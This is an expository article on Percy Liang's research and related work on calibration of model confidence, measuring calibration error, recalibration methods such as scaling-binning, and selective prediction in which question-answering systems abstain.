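# Percy Liang's research on calibration, uncertainty and selective prediction

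## What calibration means, and how it applies to predictions with many parts

Many machine-learning systems give no usable warning when they make mistakes. A handwriting-recognition system, for example, outputs a word for a smudged envelope just as it does for a clean one. Researchers who study calibration, uncertainty and selective prediction look for a number to attach to each prediction, so that a person or another program can tell which outputs to rely on and which to check.

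Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford University, has worked on this problem with students and colleagues since 2015. Four of their papers matter most. *Calibrated Structured Prediction* (2015), by Kuleshov and Liang, is about predictions with many parts. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), by Kumar, Liang and Ma, covers how to measure and correct confidence. A 2020 paper with Amita Kamath and Robin Jia is about when a question-answering system should decline to answer, and a 2021 paper with Erik Jones and colleagues is about how declining can widen accuracy gaps between groups.

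### Right numbers and right order

A confidence score is a number that expresses how likely a system's prediction is to be right. The scores are calibrated if, among predictions given probability $p$, a fraction $p$ turn out to be true. If a diagnostic system gives 1,000 patients a 0.1 probability of cancer, about 100 of them should have it. Most trained models are not calibrated, so practitioners recalibrate them. They compare the model's scores with actual outcomes on held-out labelled data, then fit a function that converts the scores into better calibrated ones without changing the model.

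Calibration alone does not make a score useful. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a set of images, half of dogs and half of cats. A model that outputs 0.5 for every image is perfectly calibrated but useless. Similarly, a classifier that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.8 is calibrated, but its scores don't help the user find the wrong answers. To do that, the scores must also rank the answers, with right ones scoring higher than wrong ones. A common measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence in language models, reports it alongside calibration measures for this reason. Conversely, halving all of a good forecaster's scores preserves their ranking but makes them badly calibrated.

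In selective prediction, a system answers only if its confidence passes a threshold and abstains otherwise. The share of inputs it answers is its coverage. According to the definitions in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026), performance depends on how well the confidence score orders inputs by likely correctness, since the threshold only sets the cutoff in that order. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison that Liang led, measures calibration and selective prediction separately because many models can sort easy cases from hard ones even when their raw probabilities are wrong.

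This limits what simple recalibration can do. A function that only stretches or squeezes the old scores keeps them in the same order. To distinguish two cases that had the same old score, a recalibrator needs other information about them, and much of the 2015 paper is about where to find it.

### Splitting the squared loss

Kuleshov and Liang start from a way of splitting forecast error that meteorologists had used for decades. Let $y$ be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let $F(x)$ be the forecast for input $x$. Let $T(x)$ be the true frequency of the event among all inputs that receive the same forecast as $x$. Then

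$$E[(y-F)^2] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}[y]}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}[T]}_{\text{sharpness}} + \underbrace{E[(T-F)^2]}_{\text{calibration error}}$$

We can derive it by writing $y-F$ as $(y-T)+(T-F)$, squaring, and averaging. The cross term vanishes because $y-T$ averages to zero within each group of inputs that share a forecast. The average of $(y-T)^2$ is the variance of $y$ minus the variance that the grouping explains.

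Uncertainty belongs to the problem and no forecaster can change it. Sharpness is how much the true frequency varies across the forecasts, and it is zero if every case gets the same one. Calibration error here is the mean squared gap between forecast and frequency. (Kumar and colleagues take the square root, which puts it back on the scale of probabilities.)

The paper gives an example with three equally likely inputs, whose true probabilities of $y=1$ are 0, 1 and 0.5. Uncertainty is 0.25, and adding it to the paper's figures gives the squared loss in the last column.

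| Forecasts for the three inputs | Calibration error | Sharpness | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.167 | 0.113 |
| 0, 0.75, 0.75 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The miscalibrated forecaster in the middle row has the lowest loss. It gives each of the three inputs a different forecast, so a recalibrator could learn to replace 0.2 with 0, 0.8 with 1 and 0.4 with 0.5. This would remove the calibration error and keep all of the sharpness. The forecaster in the bottom row gives 0.75 to two inputs that behave differently, and relabelling 0.75 can't separate them. Sharpness is a slightly weaker condition than good ranking. Swapping the 0.2 and the 0.8 would reverse the ranking but leave sharpness at 0.167, because sharpness depends only on which inputs share a forecast.

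### Events of interest

All this concerns a single yes-or-no outcome, whereas structured prediction produces an output with many connected parts, such as the letters of a word or a label for every region of a photograph. An eight-letter word in lower case has $26^8$ possible readings, about 209 billion. Nobody can calibrate the probability of each reading separately, because almost none of them will appear in the labelled data. Users also have no interest in most of them.

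Kuleshov and Liang instead have the user choose a few events of interest for each prediction, where an event is a set of possible outputs. Suppose the system reads an image as "land". The event "the whole word is right" contains only the string "land", and the event "the first letter is right" contains every string that starts with l. With one event for the word and one for each letter, there are five questions to answer instead of hundreds of thousands.

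Even then, a particular event such as "this image shows the word land" may come up only once. So the paper pools events. Draw an input at random, then draw one of its events at random, and call the forecaster perfectly calibrated if

$$P(y \in E \mid F(x,E)=p) = p.$$

Among all events of interest, pooled across all inputs, those forecast at 0.7 should occur 70% of the time. This pooling turns the structured problem back into a binary one, so the same loss decomposition applies.

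Recalibration starts with a trained model and a set of labelled inputs that were not used to train it. For every input and every event of interest, Kuleshov and Liang record in a table a few features of the event and whether it held. They then train a second model on this table to predict from the features whether an event held, minimising squared loss. They mostly use nearest neighbours, which finds the most similar events in the table (100 of them in the first experiments) and outputs the fraction that held. Their alternative is a decision tree, which divides the space of features into regions and outputs the fraction of events that held in the new event's region. The 2020 paper applies the idea of a second model to unfamiliar questions.

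Smaller regions separate more cases, which helps sharpness, but each fraction then rests on fewer examples and is noisier. In the handwriting experiments, the calibration error of both methods quickly fell below 0.001 as the recalibration set grew towards 2,000 examples. Sharpness hardly changed, because it depends on the features rather than the amount of recalibration data.

These features vary widely in how much computation they need. The ones that need the least come from simple classifiers that look at each part of the output in isolation. Others use only the model's single best output, such as the length of the word, whether it appears in a dictionary, and how far its score is above the runner-up's. Probabilities for individual parts, such as the chance that the third letter is "n" regardless of the other letters, need the most computation because the model must sum over all possible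 outputs to get them. For some models, computing that sum exactly is infeasible.

### Three tasks

Kuleshov and Liang tested the method on image classification, handwriting recognition and scene labelling. For image classification, they used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes, with 38,000 for training, 2,000 for recalibration and 20,000 for testing. The output in this task has only one part, so older methods also apply. The new method beat one that recalibrates ten one-against-the-rest classifiers and rescales their outputs to sum to 1. It seems better to calibrate the one event the user cares about, whether the top label is right, than to estimate every class probability first.

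The handwriting experiment used words written by 150 people, with 2,000 words for training, 2,000 for testing and samples of the remainder for recalibration. The scene experiment used photographs divided into about 100 regions each, with 21 possible labels per region. Of these photographs, 600 were for training, 500 for testing and up to 800 for recalibration.

The paper's figure gives losses such as 21.0 and 4.0. These must be in hundredths, because the squared difference between a probability and an outcome of 0 or 1 cannot exceed 1, so the table below divides them by 100. For comparison, the last column gives the approximate loss of a forecaster that always outputs the average accuracy, computed from the reported accuracies.

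| Event | Accuracy | Loss of raw probabilities | Loss after recalibration, all features | Loss of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One letter is right | 84% | 0.302 | 0.108 | 0.134 |
| The whole word is right | 45% | 0.210 | 0.040 | 0.248 |
| One region's label is right | 78% | 0.670 | 0.140 | 0.172 |

For letters and regions, the raw probabilities did worse than a constant prediction would have. Recalibration fixed this, but most of the improvement only brought them level with the constant, and the gain beyond that was about 0.03 in both cases.

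For whole words, two features that take almost no computation, word length and presence in a dictionary, reduced the loss from 0.210 to 0.042. Adding all the other features reduced it by only another 0.002. The score gap between the best and second-best reading, a more sophisticated feature, reached just 0.131 by itself. The paper describes the data as eight-character words, in which case length would have been constant and nearly all the improvement came from the dictionary. The original model scored letters and pairs of neighbouring letters and had no list of English words, so a reading that isn't a word is almost certainly a mistake that the model could not detect. The size of the gain therefore depends on the material. The paper suggests mail sorting as an application, but envelopes are full of surnames and postcodes, many of which aren't in a dictionary.

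### What pooling hides

The paper includes a hard case for its own definition of calibration. Suppose an output has two labels. The first is 0 or 1 on a coin flip, and the second is always 1. A forecaster assigns a probability of 0.75 to each label being 1. When the forecasts for both labels are pooled, the predicted events happen 75% of the time, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Yet 0.75 is the wrong probability for each label, and someone who asks only about the first will find that it is 1 just half the time.

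The 0.75 forecaster has an average squared loss of 0.1875, while one that outputs 0.5 and 1 has an average of 0.125. A second model trained on squared loss will therefore learn to separate the two labels if some feature distinguishes them, and will otherwise output 0.75 for both. In their reply to the paper's reviewers, Kuleshov and Liang added the condition that users must ask about the different kinds of event in roughly the proportions found in the recalibration data, which they considered reasonable in practice. This is a real restriction for a system whose users might care mainly about one field of a form, and such a system would be better off with a separate recalibrator for that field.

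### Whether structured outputs need calibration

In the published reviews of *Calibrated Structured Prediction*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference, one reviewer doubted the paper's motivation. The reviewer accepted calibration for weather forecasts, where the user wants the probability itself. But a handwriting recognizer outputs a word, and the reviewer asked why a user would be pleased with better-calibrated probabilities if accuracy suffered.

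The method doesn't reduce accuracy, because it adds uncertainty estimates to existing predictions without changing them. To show why calibration matters, Kuleshov and Liang gave two examples. A doctor who receives a diagnosis wants to know how likely it is to be right, and a voice assistant such as Siri has to determine whether it interpreted a command correctly or should ask again. The reviewer was not persuaded, and replied that the examples showed why uncertainty estimates are useful, but not why they must be calibrated.

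The reviewer has a point about Siri, because a designer can tune a threshold on any score that ranks well. Calibration starts to matter when nobody can tune the threshold for each use. Suppose a wrong action is four times as bad as asking again, and $p$ is the probability that the action is right. The assistant should act whenever $4(1-p)<1$, or $p>0.75$. If $p$ is a true frequency, this rule also works for a new command with a different ratio, without any tuning. The paper itself makes a related argument that is stronger than the ones in the reply. Modern systems chain together modules from different makers, and a score that means the same thing everywhere lets one module use another's output sensibly.

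### From handwriting to neural language systems

*Calibrating Structured Output Predictors for Natural Language Processing* (Jagannatha and Yu, 2020) applied events of interest to BERT, then a standard neural language model. The tasks were tagging parts of speech, finding names in text and picking out the passage that answers a question. The two main changes were to use boosted decision trees (many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) as the second model, and to define events over BERT's top two or three candidate outputs instead of only the best. If a tagger gets 60% of sentences right, its best outputs supply correct examples for only those sentences. The extra candidates can supply more, because the runner-up is sometimes right when the best output is wrong.

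They measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute gap between stated probability and true frequency. Researchers usually estimate ECE by sorting predictions into bins, which has its own problems. For tagging whole sentences, ECE fell from 35.1% to 1.8%. Platt scaling, an older method that fits an S-shaped curve to a single score, reduced it only to 15.9%. But boosted trees using that same score reached 2.6%, so most of the improvement came from the flexible second model and little from the new events and features.

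Their results on names in news text look like the coin-flip case in real data. Adding the second and third candidates to the pool raised ECE from about 2% to about 17%, because the trees were averaging over candidates of very different quality while the test covered only the top one. Adding each candidate's rank as a feature brought ECE back to 2%.

The method worked less well under domain shift, when the data a model is used on differs from its training data. On questions about medical records from a new source, recalibration reduced ECE from 18.7% to 12.7%, compared with 1.8% for a system trained and recalibrated on records from that source.

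### Language models and whole answers

A chatbot's answer is a much larger structured output, and the same fact can be worded in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) group answers by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. In the terms of the 2015 paper, the event of interest is the set of all strings that mean Paris. They draw 50 answers from a model for each question and use the share with the most common meaning as the model's confidence. If the model is calibrated, the most common answer is right for 70% of the questions where this share is 70%.

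Nearly all base models, which have only learned to predict text, passed when they answered directly, and even models with under a billion parameters did well. The proposed explanation is that miscalibration leaves an easy way to lower the training loss. If a model put 70% on answers that were right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from them would lower its loss, so training should lead to that change. This works only if the model can anticipate, before the first word, how its answers will be distributed. It usually can when the answer is a capital city, but often can't when the answer takes a long calculation. Consistent with this, models were poorly calibrated on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning first. Many models also lost their calibration after the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, typically becoming overconfident. The evidence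 covers more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style, but parts of the theory remain conjecture.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used multiple-choice tests to compare six open models before and after assistant training. On average, accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points and ECE rose by 13.1. The models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

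Most people who use a commercial model will simply ask it how sure it is. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and scored the stated probabilities by squared loss. They conclude that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated, but the evidence is thin. The two models concerned, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, both scored 0.103, and squared loss mixes calibration with sharpness, as the decomposition shows. A more informative result is that five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for random guessing with a stated confidence of 25%.

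With free-form answers, a model's confidence can also fail to rank right answers above wrong ones. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) reports that models searching folders of financial documents stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The test had only 41 questions, and Sánchez's own audit found that several of the paper's conclusions depend on how the automatic grader worked.

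*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) studies calibration over long stretches of text, where there may be no right answer. It compares a model's uncertainty while writing (its entropy) with how badly the model predicts human writing (its log loss). In a calibrated model, the two match. In base models, entropy rises above log loss as the text gets longer, because each odd word becomes part of the context for the next. Larger models are only slightly better calibrated on ordinary prose. At the rate the paper's simplified theory predicts for stories, cutting the calibration error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. When measured on prose, older model families barely improved with size, while newer ones improved somewhat faster than the predicted rate. Improvement is faster for computer code. Assistant training lowers entropy, and in the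 largest models lowers it too far, which fits the overconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues observed.

For factual answers, the method that most closely follows the events-of-interest approach splits a response into short claims. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline where one model extracts claims of at most 15 words, a verifier scores each claim, and a standard recalibration step adjusts the scores. A user can then check the doubtful claims and keep the rest. If an application needs a single score for the whole response, the pipeline takes the mean or minimum of the claim scores, but neither is the probability that everything in the response is true. For example, if two independent claims each have a 0.9 probability of being true, the mean and minimum are both 0.9, but the probability that both claims are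 true is 0.81.

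## How far calibration error can be measured

Anyone who recalibrates a model needs to check that the new probabilities match reality. Kumar and colleagues showed that the usual check makes the most popular recalibration methods look better than they are. They proposed a recalibration method that can be checked reliably, and showed how to do so with less data.

### Curves and bins

Scaling methods recalibrate by fitting a smooth curve that converts old scores into new ones. One such method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve. Another, temperature scaling, is common for neural networks and divides the network's raw scores by a single number before converting them into probabilities. These curves have only one or two parameters, so fitting them takes little data. If some curve in a method's family has a calibration error of $\epsilon$, the method can reach that error with on the order of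 $1/\epsilon^2$ labelled examples.

Histogram binning divides the scores into $B$ bins and outputs the average label in each one, without assuming anything about the shape of the curve. If 70 of the 100 held-out examples in a bin were positive, every later score that falls in that bin becomes 0.7. Each bin needs enough labels for a reliable average, so the total number of labels needed grows to the order of $B/\epsilon^2$.

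The calibration of a histogram-binned model is easy to test because the model has at most $B$ different outputs. Each output recurs many times in a test set, so a tester can compare it with the frequency of positive labels among those cases. A scaled model may output 0.4217 only once, and the single label that goes with it, 0 or 1, gives almost no information about how often such cases are positive.

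### Errors that cancel within a bin

To test a scaled model, testers usually get around this by sorting its forecasts into bins and comparing the average forecast with the average label in each bin. But opposite errors in the same bin can cancel. Suppose one bin holds equal numbers of forecasts of 0.42 and 0.48. Events forecast at 0.42 happen 90% of the time, and events forecast at 0.48 never happen. The average forecast and the average frequency are both 0.45, so the binned error is 0. But each forecast is off by 0.48, so the true calibration error is 0.48.

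Kumar and colleagues prove that this kind of averaging can lower the measured error but never raise it, so with unlimited test data the binned error is a lower bound on the true error. The bound can be very loose. For any choice of bins and any continuous one-to-one model, they construct a data distribution on which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49.

In 2015, Kuleshov and Liang had said the opposite, that bucketed estimates are an upper bound on the error. Their estimate differs slightly because it compares each forecast with the frequency in its bin, without averaging the forecasts first. In the example, the forecasts 0.42 and 0.48 each miss the bin's frequency of 0.45 by 0.03, so their estimate is 0.03 after taking the root. This is still far below the true error of 0.48, so bucketed estimates are not always an upper bound.

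A real model is unlikely to be this extreme, so Kumar and colleagues looked for the effect in practice. They used VGG16, a standard image classifier with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used 20,000 validation images to recalibrate the model by Platt scaling, another 5,000 to choose bins with equal numbers of images, and the other 25,000 to measure the error. With 15 bins, as in Guo and colleagues' influential 2017 paper on temperature scaling, the error appeared to be about 0.02. With finer bins, they found that it was at least twice that. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10 and for ECE.

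The choice of estimation method can matter even more. *Multi-Class Uncertainty Calibration via Mutual Information Maximization-based Binning* (2020) compares five ways of estimating ECE for another ImageNet classifier after Platt scaling. Four ways of choosing bins gave values between 0.059 and 0.063, but the fifth method, which smooths over neighbouring forecasts, gave 0.137. All five methods gave the same score for a recalibrator with binned outputs.

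### Fitting a curve and then binning it

The method that Kumar and colleagues propose, scaling-binning, combines the two families. It splits the recalibration data into three parts:

1. Fit a curve to the first part by minimising squared error, much as Platt scaling does.
2. Apply the curve to the second part, and choose $B$ bins that each contain an equal number of the fitted values.
3. Apply the curve to the third part, and average the fitted values in each bin. The model outputs this average for every later input that lands in the bin.

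Histogram binning would average the labels in the last step. Labels are noisy because each is 0 or 1, whereas the fitted values in a bin usually lie close together. If a bin runs from 0.6 to 0.7, contains ten examples and has a true frequency of 0.65, the average of its labels has a standard error of about 0.15. The average of its fitted values has a standard error of about 0.009 if they are spread evenly across the bin.

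Scaling-binning therefore needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2 + B$ examples, compared with $B/\epsilon^2$ for histogram binning. The $1/\epsilon^2$ examples are for fitting the curve, which is done only once, so each additional bin adds few examples. For 100 bins and a target error of 0.02, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, scaling-binning needs 2,600 examples and histogram binning needs 250,000.

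The theorem behind this assumes that the curve has a fixed number of parameters, varies smoothly and never maps two scores to the same value, and that the fitting procedure converges on the best curve as the data grows. Under these conditions, the squared calibration error is at most twice that of the best curve in the family, plus $\epsilon^2$, so the bound is weak if no curve in the family fits the data well. But the final model has only $B$ outputs, so its owner can measure the error and try another family of curves if the fit is bad.

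On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 recalibration examples and 100 bins for each class, scaling-binning had a 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning. On ImageNet, with the same amount of data and 100 bins for the model's top answer, the error was nearly five times lower. These settings favour scaling-binning because they leave histogram binning with about ten labels per bin. With one or five bins, the two methods did about equally well on ImageNet. For the top answer on CIFAR-10, histogram binning was better with few bins, and scaling-binning was better only above about 30. Kumar and colleagues advise practitioners to try both methods when using few bins.

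Binning reduces sharpness. If a model replaced the 0.42 and 0.48 of the earlier example with 0.45, it would be perfectly calibrated, but it would no longer separate events that usually happen from events that never do. The reduction is small when bins are narrow and the curve is smooth, and Kumar and colleagues prove that binning increases the squared loss by at most order $1/B$. Binning also limits selective prediction, because all inputs in a bin share one score and a threshold has to accept or reject them together.

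### Correcting for noise

Even when a model has only a few possible outputs, the obvious estimate of its calibration error is too high. Let $s$ be one of the outputs, $\hat p_s$ the share of the $n$ test examples that receive it, and $\hat y_s$ the average label among those examples. The plugin estimator puts these observed values straight into the definition of squared calibration error:

$$\hat{\mathcal E}^2_{\text{plugin}} = \sum_s \hat p_s\,(s-\hat y_s)^2$$

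Suppose a perfectly calibrated model always faces events with a 50% chance, and its forecasts, all very close to 0.5, fall into 100 bins with 10 test labels each. The true error is 0. But the ten labels in a bin usually don't split evenly, and because the plugin estimate squares each bin's deviation, deviations in opposite directions don't cancel. The average of ten labels has variance $0.25/10$, so the expected plugin estimate is 0.025. Its square root is about 0.16, which would look like serious miscalibration.

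The debiased estimator subtracts an estimate of this variance for each output. If $n_s$ is the number of test examples that receive output $s$, then

$$\hat{\mathcal E}^2_{\text{debiased}} = \hat{\mathcal E}^2_{\text{plugin}} - \sum_s \hat p_s\,\frac{\hat y_s(1-\hat y_s)}{n_s-1}$$

In the example, $\hat y_s(1-\hat y_s)$ averages 0.225, and dividing by 9 gives exactly the 0.025 that must be subtracted. The correction is right only on average, so an individual estimate can be slightly negative.

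Bröcker, and separately Ferro and Fricker, proposed the formula in meteorology in 2012. Kumar and colleagues later proved how much data it saves. To estimate the squared error to within half of its true value, the plugin estimator needs a number of test examples proportional to $B$, while the debiased one needs a number proportional to $\sqrt B$, again ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 bins, this is a tenfold difference. The plugin estimator's biases all have the same sign, so they add up across bins. Once the correction removes them, the remaining errors are random and partly cancel. The proof requires that no bin have far fewer examples than the rest, which is why scaling-binning uses bins with equal numbers of examples.

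In a test on CIFAR-10, Kumar and colleagues drew small samples from 7,000 images and compared each estimate of calibration error with the value for all 7,000. The debiased estimates were closer than those without debiasing, especially with small samples or 100 bins. For ECE, which uses absolute gaps, they found no simple formula for the bias, so they approximated it by simulation. This also worked well in their experiments, but they have no proof for it.

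A binned estimate of a scaled model's calibration error can thus be too low, because errors cancel within wide bins, or too high, because narrow bins add noise that looks like error. The noise also matters for the ImageNet test, since an uncorrected estimate would rise with the number of bins even if finer bins revealed no hidden error.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that the noise can reverse a conclusion. After temperature scaling, the ECE of image classifiers was nearly linear in their error rate, but whether more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated depended on the number of bins. This happened because the bias varies with accuracy and is largest for models that are right about half the time, whose labels are the noisiest.

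Debiasing also does not show whether a small estimate is evidence of miscalibration. In *T-Cal*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2022) compared debiased estimates with a statistical test of each model's calibration, using classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The estimates were typically very small and had no clear relation to the test results. A user deciding whether a model is calibrated should therefore run a test or compute a confidence interval rather than rely on the estimate alone.

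### Calibration scores for language models

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* includes calibration in its standard comparison of 30 language models. For each task, it sorts a model's answers by probability into ten bins of equal size and computes ECE. It also reports two measures of selective prediction: accuracy on the 10% of questions where the model is most confident, and the AUC for accuracy against coverage, where higher is better. The selective measures use the probabilities only to rank the answers and need no bins, so neither cancellation nor the choice of bins affects them.

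The comparison found no general link between accuracy and calibration. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, more accurate models were better calibrated, with a correlation above 0.8. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage, more accurate models had higher calibration error, with a correlation above 0.85. Although the two tasks are similar, a model's calibration on one is a poor guide to its calibration on the other. Part of the contrast could come from the measurement, because the models differ in accuracy and using ten bins for all of them does not make the noise equal.

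The noise is noticeable at ordinary test sizes. With 1,000 questions, each of the ten bins holds 100 answers. A perfectly calibrated model that is right half the time and always has confidence close to 0.5 would have an expected ECE of about 0.04.

Ten bins remain common. *ChEF* (2023), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, uses ten equal-sized bins, and *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) uses ten bins for 80 models. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) cites the 2019 paper's warning about underestimation but argues that it matters little when comparing ECE values. That would be true if every value were off by the same amount, but the bias varies with accuracy, so the argument is safest for comparing models or conditions with similar accuracy.

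Some later papers measure calibration error more carefully. *h-calibration* (2025) includes a debiased ECE among its measures, but only for bins with equal numbers of examples. Bins of equal width can be nearly empty, and the correction term divides by the number of labels in the bin minus one, so it is undefined for a bin with only one. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next, on the assumption that a dip is probably noise.

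When calibration is measured on pooled data, errors on different kinds of cases can cancel out. The 2015 paper described this weakness, and better bins cannot fix it. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (2024) found that language models that seemed well calibrated on average were significantly miscalibrated on narrower slices of the data. Errors can also cancel out between predicted classes. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) proves that the usual ECE is never larger than a version that takes into account the predicted class as well as the confidence. Measuring each subject or class separately fixes the problem but requires more labels.

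### The case for plain histogram binning

The 2019 paper presents histogram binning as reliable but wasteful of data. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, argue that it wastes less than the theory had suggested. Practitioners normally use the same data to place the bin boundaries and to average the labels. Earlier proofs required separate data for each step, because choosing boundaries from the scores seemed to break the independence that the proofs rely on. Gupta and Ramdas show that leaving the boundary examples out of the averages is enough to preserve it, because once the boundary scores are known, the other examples in a bin behave like independent draws from that bin.

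With $n$ examples and $B$ bins, they prove that with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every output is within

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2B/\alpha)}{2(\lfloor n/B\rfloor-1)}}$$

of the true frequency. For ten bins and $\alpha=0.1$, about 2,900 examples are enough to keep every output within 0.1. By their calculation, the earlier theory needed about 17,500 examples for a weaker guarantee, one that covers a typical prediction instead of every bin at once. They suggest five bins for 1,000 examples, ten for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000. By this standard, the 100 bins that Kumar and colleagues used with 1,000 examples are far too many for histogram binning.

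Gupta and Ramdas also compared the methods on predicting which credit-card customers would default. They gave both methods the same Platt-scaled scores and ten bins, so the only difference was whether each bin averaged fitted values or labels. With 1,000 examples, scaling-binning was nearly the best of all the methods they tried. With 3,000 it was still competitive, except at the strictest tolerances, and with 7,000 histogram binning beat it. This is expected, because an average of fitted values keeps any error in the fitted curve however much data there is, while an average of labels converges on the true frequency. Scaling-binning therefore seems most useful when labels are scarce, which is the situation Kumar and colleagues designed it for.

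Gupta and Ramdas also criticize the scaling-binning theorem, which compares the result with the best available curve. An earlier paper, *Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020), studied which methods can guarantee calibration for every possible data distribution. Gupta and Ramdas explain that this work implies that on some distributions every one-to-one curve is badly calibrated, which makes the comparison useless. But the work also supports the central argument of the 2019 paper, because it proves that any method with a guarantee for every distribution must have discrete outputs, which rules out Platt and temperature scaling.

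### Certifying a model without bins

Kumar and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether another measure of calibration would work for scaling methods. In *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025), Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues keep the usual measure, the average absolute gap between forecast and true frequency, and ask what a tester must assume to put an upper bound on it. An upper bound is more useful than a lower one to someone who has to show that a model is safe to use. Some assumption is necessary because, as Lee and colleagues had shown, the error can be impossible to estimate even if the true frequency changes continuously with the forecast, since it can still fluctuate too quickly to detect from any sample.

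One option is to assume a limit on how much the frequency rises and falls in total as the score increases. If higher scores always mean a higher frequency, the total cannot exceed 1. Ciosek and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for a classifier that has learned to tell positive cases from negative ones. It fails in the example with 0.42 and 0.48, where the frequency drops from 0.90 to 0, and no finite sample can confirm that the assumption holds.

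They prefer to change the model by adding a little random noise to each output. The noise blurs nearby forecasts together, so the true frequency can no longer change abruptly from one forecast to the next. They prove a limit on how fast it can change for any original model. As with binning, a user who sees only the blurred forecast cannot tell apart the cases it merges, so errors that cancel out among those cases no longer count as errors of the new model. The certificate applies only to the noisy model. In tests on film reviews, spam and images, noise with a scale of about 0.016 made almost no difference to AUROC.

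Ciosek and colleagues report that the method needs about ten million labelled examples to certify the error to about 0.02. Their theory implies that the gap between the bound and the true error shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size. At that rate, a test set of 10,000 examples would leave a gap of about 0.2, which is too wide for most purposes. In simulations, ordinary binned ECE was very competitive on three of four artificial problems. On the fourth, it stayed wrong no matter how much data was used, and a tester with real data can't know which kind of problem they face. The proofs cover only yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a model's top answer is right, and not the calibration of all its class probabilities together.

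## When a model should decline to answer

In *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) aimed for a system that either gives the right answer or outputs "don't know". This goal is stricter than answering whenever a confidence score passes a threshold, which doesn't guarantee that any single answer is right.

### Answering only when every rule agrees

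The task was to translate questions about geography into database queries. The training examples pair whole questions with whole queries, without showing which word produces which part of the query. Many mappings from words to query parts may therefore fit all the examples. The system answers a new question only if every mapping that fits the examples gives the same output.

If the true mapping is in the family that the system considers, and the training data has no errors, then the true mapping is one of those that fit the data. So when all the mappings that fit agree on an answer, that answer is correct. No other rule that guarantees correct answers under these assumptions can answer more questions, because on any question left over, at least two of these mappings disagree and either could be the true one.

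Suppose the training examples are "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa". Taking the query for "cities in Ohio", subtracting the one for "cities in Iowa" and adding the one for "area of Iowa" gives the query for "area of Ohio". All mappings that fit the three examples must give this result, even if they differ in what "of" contributes. There may be infinitely many such mappings, but the system doesn't have to check them all. Khani and colleagues prove that comparing two suitably random ones is enough, with probability 1.

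The guarantee holds even if the test questions look nothing like the training questions. An adversary who chooses the questions can only make the system abstain more often. But the guarantee requires the true mapping to be in the family, and in real language it usually isn't. For example, "largest" means longest for a river and biggest for a city, so the experiments used pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words.

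On GeoQuery, a standard set of such questions, the system trained on 600 examples. It gave complete queries for 59% of the 280 test questions, and all of them were correct. Since that is only about 165 answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 2%. The best ordinary system at the time got 91.1% right, but without any guarantee.

The rule is of little use for large neural networks. They are so flexible that networks fitting the same training data can disagree on almost any new question, so the system would nearly always abstain.

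### Familiar and unfamiliar questions in one test

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) dropped the guarantee and asked how many questions a neural system can answer while staying at a chosen accuracy. Their test mixes questions that resemble the training data with questions that don't, because users ask both kinds.

The system was BERT, trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages where each answer is a stretch of the passage. The unfamiliar questions came from five other datasets, with material such as news articles and trivia. Each experiment used one of these as the known outside dataset, from which the developer had 2,000 labelled examples, and another as the unknown outside dataset, which appeared only in the test. The test set mixed 4,000 SQuAD questions with 4,000 from the unknown dataset. The main results are averages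 over all 20 possible pairings.

BERT correctly answered 81% of the SQuAD questions and between 18% and 48% of those in the other datasets. A model that refused every unfamiliar question would therefore withhold many correct answers.

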